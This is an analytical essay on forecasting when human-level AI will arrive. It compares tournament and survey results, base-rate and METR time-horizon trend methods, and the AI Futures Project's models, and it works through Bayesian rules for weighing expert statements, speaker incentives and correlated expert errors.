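Forecasters who expected little change in the wider economy have been right so far. Todd says that no large effects on GDP or employment had appeared by October 2026, as he and most others expected. The AI Digest group overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

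AI companies' revenue has grown faster than some forecasts predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, written as an aggressive scenario, had the largest AI company at $38 billion in annual revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved only 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Use at work also grew faster than most panelists expected. They thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

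These results are compatible because buying AI is much easier than reorganizing an economy around it. A firm can pay for AI long before it changes its staffing. Tens of billions of dollars is also an enormous sum for a young company but small compared with the output of a country like the United States. Similarly, the climate forecasts in the XPT failed because a method that works in principle may still take years to become cheap and common.

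GDP is also not very difficult to forecast over 18 months, because national economies rarely change course that quickly. Assuming no change would have worked equally well. The result supports caution about how soon AI will transform the economy, but it has little bearing on the 2030s. It is also weak evidence against early dates for HLMI, which doesn't depend on adoption.

### How much can a few years of results show?

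Experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on many tests, but these errors are weaker evidence that they generally expect progress to be too slow than they would be if the test results were independent. When a new model is better at reasoning, its scores on mathematics, programming and computer use tend to rise together. Epoch AI suggests that one underlying ability may explain why scores on the tests in its survey are correlated. If so, one mistake about that ability would make a forecaster miss on every test.

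The four XPT results show how much this matters. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply that the chance of all four happening was

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086

or about 0.2%. Few people would put that down to bad luck. But suppose the results were so closely linked that whenever the least likely one happened, the others did too. The chance of all four would then be 8.6%, the same as for the olympiad gold alone. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

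The comparison between groups also depends on whether the results were linked. For the superforecasters, the same calculations give about 0.003% if the results were independent and 2.3% if they were fully linked. The four results therefore favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they were fully linked. The lower ratio is still evidence for the experts, but not enough to settle a disagreement about the 2040s.

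Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones at all. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The results therefore support both sets of dates equally well, though the AI Futures Project remarks that, taken naively, the group's accuracy on tests would suggest that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030.

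This can happen because people may agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone can expect rapid progress on tests, as Lifland does, and still share Erdil's long timeline if they think the tests leave out most of what makes human workers useful. More test scores won't resolve that disagreement. Forecasts about what AI does in real jobs would be more informative, and Epoch AI recommends collecting more data of that kind.

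A single surprising outcome can also mislead. The 2023 ESPAI asked about 39 tasks, and a survey with so many forecasts will usually contain some large misses even if the respondents are well calibrated. The mathematics problem stands out because it is both famous and extreme. Testing whether researchers generally predict progress too late would require grading all 39 forecasts, including those for tasks that AI still can't do by their predicted dates. This would also show whether their predictions are too late for intellectual work and too early for physical work, which an average error would hide.

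It is also unsafe to adjust every new forecast to offset the latest error. Someone who concluded from Simon's error that AI experts are too optimistic, and so moved their dates for the olympiad gold or the mathematics problem later, would have made those forecasts less accurate. Moving forecasts earlier to correct for recent pessimism could also make them less accurate if progress slows down.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and one of them is close to a question about human-level AI. Participants gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts said 9% and the superforecasters 1%. A reader who finds the two forecasts equally credible today should become 90% confident in the experts' forecast if Bostrom says yes, because 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) is 0.9. If he doesn't, the reader's confidence in the superforecasters' forecast should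 rise only from 50% to about 52%, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

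## When should technical insight outweigh base rates and trends?

Two forecasters can agree on everything AI has done so far and still predict dates for human-level AI that are decades apart. One counts the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build it, and gets a date near the end of the century. The other extends the recent growth in AI's abilities and gets a date within a few years. A specialist may distrust both methods and reason instead from how AI research works.

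### Where the two views come from

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how long they would need to finish a draft, and their answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The book took another eight years to finish.

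Fox had known these facts, but his written estimate was as short as everyone else's. Like his colleagues, he had forecast from the team's plans and progress. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this error in a 1979 paper on intuitive prediction, arguing that people rely on details of the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out. In 1993, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named forecasting from the details of a case the inside view and forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases the outside view.

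The psychologist Philip Tetlock found similar weaknesses in experts on politics and economics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own subjects than in others, and simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. Those who explained everything through one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty, while those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them did better.

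These findings are a good reason to start from past cases, but they apply less directly to AI. Fox could remember other textbook teams, whereas nobody can look up how long other civilizations took to build human-level AI. Tetlock's experts forecast elections and wars, where specialists have fewer stable mechanisms to reason from than they do in engineering.

### Counting the years of failure

The simplest base-rate forecast uses only the number of years in which AI researchers have failed to reach human level. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this in the eighteenth century. Let p be the unknown chance of success in any one year, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. Dividing the average for n + m failures by the average for n gives the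 chance of m more years without success:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and counting each year since then as a failure gives n = 70. The chance of ten more failures is 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is about 12%. The chance rises to 22% within twenty years and reaches 50% in 2097.

Applied in 1956, however, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Tom Davidson tried to fix this in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, f, so that the chance of success within m years becomes

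m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

To choose f, he compared AGI with other things that people have pursued for a long time, such as the central goals of ambitious research fields and proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. He favored values between 1/1000 and 1/100. The choice of f matters a great deal, as does the starting date:

| Assumptions | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | 50% after |
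|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, starting in 1956 | 12% | 22% | 71 years |
| Laplace's rule, starting in 2012, when deep learning took off | 40% | 57% | 15 years |
| Laplace's rule, starting in 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote about what computing machines could do | 5% | 10% | 184 years |
| First-year chance of 1/100, starting in 1956 | 6% | 11% | 169 years |
| First-year chance of 1/300, starting in 1956 | 3% | 5% | 369 years |

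Someone who starts the count in 2012 assumes that earlier methods could not have succeeded, so earlier years don't count as real attempts. That assumption is a technical judgment, even though the resulting forecast looks like a simple count.

Davidson also counted research effort instead of years. If researchers do as much work on AI in the next ten years as in the previous seventy, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in those ten years when applied to units of work, compared with 12% when applied to years. Davidson's central estimate, based on several versions with lower starting chances, was about 8% by 2036.

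All of these calculations leave out partial progress. Laplace's rule gives 12% whether the best AI of 2026 writes software or can only play checkers. That is a sensible estimate for someone who knows only that AI hasn't reached human level, but everyone who makes these forecasts now knows more than that.

### Extending a trend

A trend forecast does use partial progress. The most popular trend in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then has an AI attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve for the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, which has the form

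1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long, so reaching it would take about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2), or nine and a half months at that pace. AI would then succeed half the time at month-long tasks by early September 2027.

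Whether the trend will continue is a matter of judgment, and so is how fast it has been. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The choice of tasks also affects it. When METR (2026) revised its task set, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The wait from 27 hours depends on both the doubling time and the target:

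| Doubling time | Wait for a working month (167 hours) | Wait for a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8 months | 18 months |
| 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 135 days | 12 months | 28 months |
| 210 days | 18 months | 43 months |

The fastest and slowest rates give dates ten months apart for the working month and more than two years apart for the working year. The gap keeps growing for more distant targets.

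Technical knowledge can suggest when a trend will break. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the revision, argues that the faster pace came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it became a large part, so the post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year, the fast pace the post described, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026. The prediction could still prove right in 2027.

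A single new measurement is a poor reason to abandon a trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided that her forecast was much too conservative. But METR's new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though it isn't a clean test because it comes from new tasks.

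The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks by a little over four months either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

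Some doublings of task length may also be easier for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Models would therefore have seemed to improve unusually fast as they passed through that range. The best models are now well beyond it, so forecasters should be wary of including that period when they estimate the current pace.

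### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and background knowledge that a new hire lacks. METR says its two-hour tasks are closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who already knows the project could do. It also says AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

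Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of the difference. He converted general benchmark scores into time horizons and got 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best AI in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company, which works out to about 12 minutes. Going from 12 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.7 doublings, or almost three years at METR's pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

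The 133-fold gap may be an overestimate. Naam discusses the objections that general benchmark scores may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But even a gap a tenth as large would delay the date by over a year.

METR's newer tests also show a gap between how models perform on checkable tasks and on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who cares about automated research has to decide how much of that research resembles these judgment tasks.

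The reliability a job requires also matters. Suppose an AI's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability then takes another 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), which adds more than eight months. Many jobs need even higher reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks.

Using other trends to forecast AGI also requires deciding what counts as its arrival. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated that if the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. Either growth slows before then or the economy becomes very different, and we can't tell which from the calculation. The group gives the method some weight but notes that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

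### A forecast from the inside

The AI Futures Project also builds the best-known detailed model of how AI could automate its own development. The model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI. It then estimates how much the automated coder would speed up research and how soon more capable AI would follow.

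At first the model relied on the measured trend in METR's time horizon, but someone had to judge what horizon an automated coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, initially required tasks that take a person three years, at 80% reliability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he reduced this to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him. With his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the predicted date more than six months earlier.

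In August the group began to favor a different measure, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If this speedup is now u, the automated coder corresponds to a speedup of U, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give Kokotajlo's estimates as a twofold current speedup, a 20-fold speedup for the automated coder and a doubling time of five months. The wait for the automated coder is then 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold speedup, and the group thought the data might support a doubling time of 3.5 months. With those inputs, the wait falls to nine months. With the 1.2-fold speedup at the top of METR's experimental estimates and Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, the wait is 33 months. Uncertainty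 about the current speedup and the doubling time therefore moves the forecast by two years.

Kokotajlo's published dates have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Event | His median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
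| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the 2028 date and notes that he had expected 2027 when the project began. The later date in December followed a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that this speed-up was already large.

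Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something important. It would be a fault if others could predict the direction of the next change, but these changes were first to later dates and then to earlier ones. Their size still shows how much the result depends on the model's assumptions. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* said in 2025 that intuitive judgment was necessary because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

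Lifland and colleagues combined several methods in the November forecast. They extrapolated the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose worthwhile experiments, and got July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they extrapolated from employees' reports of how much faster they work, they got mid-2028. They also ran their full model, kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, and got a median of February 2027.

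The February date needs caution because it comes from a small and unusual group of simulations that happen to match today's speed. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. The team looked for the reason the model had been wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Without one, matching today's speed doesn't guarantee that a simulation describes next year correctly. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, though they rely on much of the same evidence about Anthropic.

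### When neither side persuades the other

In 2022, the XPT brought together people who forecast in different ways and paid them to persuade each other. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI.

This disagreement was more about danger than dates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that both groups thought AGI fairly likely by 2100. When the organizers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Experts did expect AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test sooner, in 2045, while superforecasters expected it in 2060.

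The tournament also wasn't a very good test of whether arguments can persuade people. Participants recall arguing in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, said discussion was spread across 59 questions and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

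Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that researchers often can't see an advance coming even when it is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than when they had said AGI was decades away.

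His examples are memorable partly because the advances happened, while inventors who said fifty years and were right tend to be forgotten. But if he is correct that researchers are as likely to say "fifty years" when an advance is two years away as when it is fifty years away, hearing them say it shouldn't change a forecaster's probabilities. His argument is a reason to discount experts' confidence that AGI is far off, but not a reason to expect AGI soon. Both XPT groups gave low odds to test results that AI later achieved, which fits his pattern, as does the survey forecast of 2054 for the famous mathematics problem. The survey is the better evidence because its respondents were AI researchers, and most of McCluskey's fellow XPT participants weren't.

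In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo criticized the other side of the debate for using "outside view" to mean many things, including counting similar cases, extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing ideas that sound strange. Evidence that counting similar cases works doesn't show that the other methods do. He suggested dropping the phrase and naming the method. The calculations above support him. Laplace's rule and METR's trend are both outside views, but Laplace's rule gives even odds of human-level AI by 2097, while METR's trend implies that AI will be able to do month-long software tasks in less than a year.

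The XPT participants had the same difficulty. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Skeptics also compared AI with technologies such as the internet, which they said had affected economic growth less than people predicted. McCluskey had his own rough trend, in which the share of human thinking that the most general AI could replace had grown from under 1% to around 10% in a decade. Each side could therefore claim an outside view, and the tournament had no agreed way to decide which comparison was best.

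Defenders of base rates reply that without them people believe whichever story is told best. A forecast that depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has only a 33% chance of coming true. Kahneman's team had a believable plan but didn't foresee most of what would delay them. On this view, the superforecasters were wise not to give in to arguments they couldn't refute. But the same stubbornness would also keep forecasters committed to a badly chosen base rate, so the fact that they weren't persuaded doesn't show who was right.

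The experts and superforecasters did agree on questions with a clear historical record, such as how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency and how much the planet would warm. According to Astral Codex Ten, centuries of data suggest about a 20% chance that a natural pandemic will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. Experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%, which is reasonable because medicine has improved. Both groups seem to have started near the historical rate and adjusted it for a known cause, and their answers were only four percentage points apart.

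### Matching the method to the question

Base rates work best when many similar cases have already finished, as with delayed projects or natural pandemics. A forecaster can use them to judge a company's promise to release a product by June without knowing how the product works. Trends are better for predicting how a consistently measured quantity, such as a test score, will change over the next few doublings.

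Technical insight should outweigh a trend when it identifies a specific cause that is about to change, and preferably when it also includes a prediction of what will happen if it is right. The argument about reinforcement learning meets both criteria, unlike the claim that "current methods lack real understanding," which includes no measurable cause and no date by which progress should slow. Technical insight is also needed to judge whether a test resembles the work that matters, since the trend line doesn't show this.

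Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way of combining the views. Start with the average for similar cases, then move toward the expert's estimate by a fraction c that depends on how well such experts predict:

forecast = average + c × (expert's estimate − average)

Kahneman and Tversky's "Intuitive Prediction" gives an example in which books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, the editor's estimate gets a weight, c, of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. Someone could estimate c for AI researchers by checking how often they predict the order of two milestones correctly. Researchers expected AI to wire a house before it solved a famous mathematics problem, and they may have that order wrong. For AGI,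 though, there is no average to start from and no record of past estimates.

Forecasters can instead give each method a weight. Suppose someone trusts a trend-based model and Laplace's rule equally, and the model gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2036 while the rule gives 12%. The combined forecast is 51%. Now suppose the trend-based view gives an 80% chance that AI will complete month-long tasks by the end of 2027, and the skeptical view gives 20%. If AI reaches that milestone, the weight on the trend-based view should rise to 80%, and the combined forecast to about 74%. If it doesn't, the weight should fall to 20% and the forecast to about 28%. Updating the weights helps only if the two views disagree about the milestone, and people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late have often made similar forecasts of test scores.

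Agreement between forecasting methods adds less confidence when the methods could all be wrong for the same reason. In August, Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that their three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, but survey respondents and prediction-market traders read the same news.

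How much to trust a model as a whole remains a personal judgment, and that judgment mostly affects the late end of a forecast. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on the same model and published their August forecasts together. Their dates for a 10% chance of an automated coder were close, at January and June 2027, but for a 90% chance Kokotajlo gave April 2030 and Lifland gave October 2070.

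## How far should an expert's view move someone else's forecast?

Most people who hear an expert predict AGI already have some opinion about it. Adopting the expert's forecast outright or ignoring it wastes relevant knowledge, either theirs or the expert's. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), the decision analyst Peter Morris worked out how to move part of the way toward an expert's view. He treated an expert's statement as data, much like a reading from an instrument, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what a listener should conclude from it.

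### A statement as data

The force of a statement depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the expert would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. The listener writes their own forecast as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, meaning that AI will match people at most cognitive work by the end of 2031. The head of an AI company then announces that AGI is near. The reader thinks this person would be 90% likely to say so if it were true and 70% likely if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by this ratio gives odds of about 0.55 to 1, or a 36% chance. The forecast rises by only about six points because the reader thought the announcement was likely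 whether or not AGI was near.

Suppose a well-known skeptic announces that AGI is near. The reader would have put the chance of this reversal at 40% if AGI were near and 10% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the reader's forecast that AGI is near from 30% to 63%.

The same figures also give the new forecast when an expert doesn't make the statement. The chance that the company head declines to say AGI is near is 10% if it is near and 30% if it isn't, so the forecast falls to 12.5% if they decline. The chance that the skeptic stays skeptical is 60% if AGI is near and 90% if it isn't, so the forecast falls to 22% if they do. A reader who raises their forecast each time a skeptic changes their mind therefore has to lower it a little each time one doesn't. Otherwise the forecast will drift toward early dates whether or not AGI is near.

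Morris also proved in *Combining Expert Judgments* that when a calibrated expert gives a whole distribution, the listener should multiply the expert's probability for each outcome by their own, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030, 40% from 2031 to 2045 and 40% later, and the expert gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The products are 12%, 12% and 4%, which rescale to 43%, 43% and 14%. An expert who put a third on each period would leave the listener's forecast unchanged.

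This rule is risky for AI timelines because nobody can check an expert's calibration on AGI, and the expert may have formed their view from things the reader already knows. If two people start at even odds and both move to 70% after reading the same report, multiplying their odds gives 84%, which counts the report twice. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzes this problem. Readers of public forecasts usually can't ask what the expert had read, because the expert gave the judgment for some other purpose. *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis* calls this the "textbook problem". Often the best these readers can do is estimate a rough likelihood ratio for the expert's statement.

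### Speakers with something to gain

Incentives weaken testimony by making a speaker more likely to say that AGI is near when it isn't. Suppose a disinterested researcher would say "near" with 80% probability if AGI were near and 20% if it weren't. Now suppose that the researcher runs an AI company, and that there is some chance that self-interest decides the answer, so that they say "near" whatever they believe:

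| Chance that self-interest decides | Says "near" if it is | Says "near" if it isn't | Reader's forecast moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 25% | 85% | 40% | 48% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 75% | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Self-interest shrinks the update, but even in the last row the forecast doesn't fall below 30%. A reader would need a further reason to treat a chief executive's prediction as a sign that AGI is far away, such as evidence that companies talk about AGI most when their products disappoint. If company leaders have recently been only a little too optimistic, as Todd found, the last row discounts their predictions too much.

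A company's official forecast can also stay in place after the company has stopped believing it. In the LessWrong discussion *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, one contributor guessed that the date was a slightly stale "company line" that nobody had rescinded and nobody mentioned unless asked. If so, Anthropic would have kept the forecast whether or not it still believed it, and a reader learns almost nothing from the fact that it hasn't been withdrawn.

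One way around the problem is to look for changes in what the same person says, since a constant incentive can't explain a change. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes such a change in the forecasts of Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind. He long said that AGI was five to ten years away, shortened this to three to five at the start of 2026, and by October was saying two to three.

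Much of that change is just time passing. Three to five years from January 2026 means early 2029 to early 2031, and two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029, so the middle of the range moved about nine months earlier. But according to 80,000 Hours, Hassabis was already saying three to five years in January 2025, which would mean 2028 to 2030. Since then, the middle of his range has moved slightly later.

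Statements against a speaker's interest need less of a discount. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil co-founded an AI company and might be expected to talk up automation, but he gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. However, he has a public reputation for long timelines to protect, so not all of his incentives favor early dates.

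### A skeptic's reversal

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November 2026. A year earlier, in Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" but "explosively bullish in the long term". He argued that AI companies wouldn't need to train so many separate skills into their models if they were close to an AI that learned as people do. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027.

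Patel's reversal should probably move a reader less than the imaginary skeptic's did, because Patel was only a moderate skeptic, and he interviews AI researchers but isn't one. He also hasn't entirely given up his earlier argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. A reader who thinks a reversal like his had a 40% chance of happening if AGI were near and a 25% chance if it weren't would raise their forecast from 30% to 41%, compared with 63% for the imaginary skeptic.

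Even that may be too much, since Patel's evidence is public. He cites METR's report on Anthropic, recent AI results in mathematics, and OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of coding agents. The tenth who used them most went from around $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer. A reader who has already taken this evidence into account should ask how likely Patel was to change his mind *given that evidence*. If it would have convinced him whether or not AGI was near, his reversal is no further evidence that AGI is near.

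Patel's argument may still be useful. He thinks AI research suits today's models better than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly want to know which training recipe works, while mathematicians care more about new concepts than about long lists of solved problems. A reader who finds this convincing should change their forecast because of the argument, but shouldn't change it further because Patel made it.

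An expert who changes their view late may also be responding to evidence that was already available. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that many people who revised their timelines in November should have done so months earlier. He asks whether they really needed METR staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people are now overreacting.

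Readers also hear more about skeptics who convert than about those who don't. Suppose there are twenty prominent skeptics, each with the earlier example's 40% chance of converting if AGI is near and 10% chance if it isn't. If AGI isn't near, the chance that at least one converts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it is near, at least one conversion is almost certain. So a reader who learns only that *some* skeptic has converted should move from 30% to about 33%. They should move to 63% only if they had picked out that skeptic in advance.

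It therefore helps to look for people who held firm or moved the other way. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists several well-informed people who doubt that superintelligence is imminent, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings about Anthropic, then grew less comfortable with the position he had endorsed. He points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that the report is about automating AI research, so it provides no evidence about whether progress will stall between that point and AI that beats experts in every field.

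### A thousand experts or three?

When several experts agree, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios only if their errors are independent. Multiplying the ratios of ten company heads like the first one would give about 12, enough to raise the forecast from 30% to 84%. That is far too much, because people with similar jobs, similar incentives and the same news are likely to make similar errors.

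Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, every expert's estimate has the same error variance, σ², and every pair of experts has the same correlation, r, between their errors. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

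σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

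The effective number of experts can't exceed 1/r, however many join. If r is 0.3, the ten company heads count as 2.7, their combined ratio is about 2, and the forecast rises to 46% instead of 84%. With a thousand company heads, it would still not exceed 50%.

The correlation that matters is between the experts' errors, and a survey can't reveal it. Suppose each researcher's date for human-level AI contains a personal error with a standard deviation of 20 years, plus an error with a standard deviation of 13 years that they all share. The correlation is 13²/(13² + 20²), or about 0.3. The standard error calculated from the spread of 1,000 answers would be 20/√1,000, or 0.6 years. But averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, so the average date will typically be off by about 13 years.

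A reader therefore has to guess the correlation r. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) tested experimentally how well people judge correlations. Direct estimates varied less than estimates derived from other kinds of questions, and averaging the results of several methods could improve accuracy. There is no record of AGI dates to check such estimates against, so it is safer to try several values. A large survey is worth about ten independent opinions if r is 0.1, and about two if r is 0.5.

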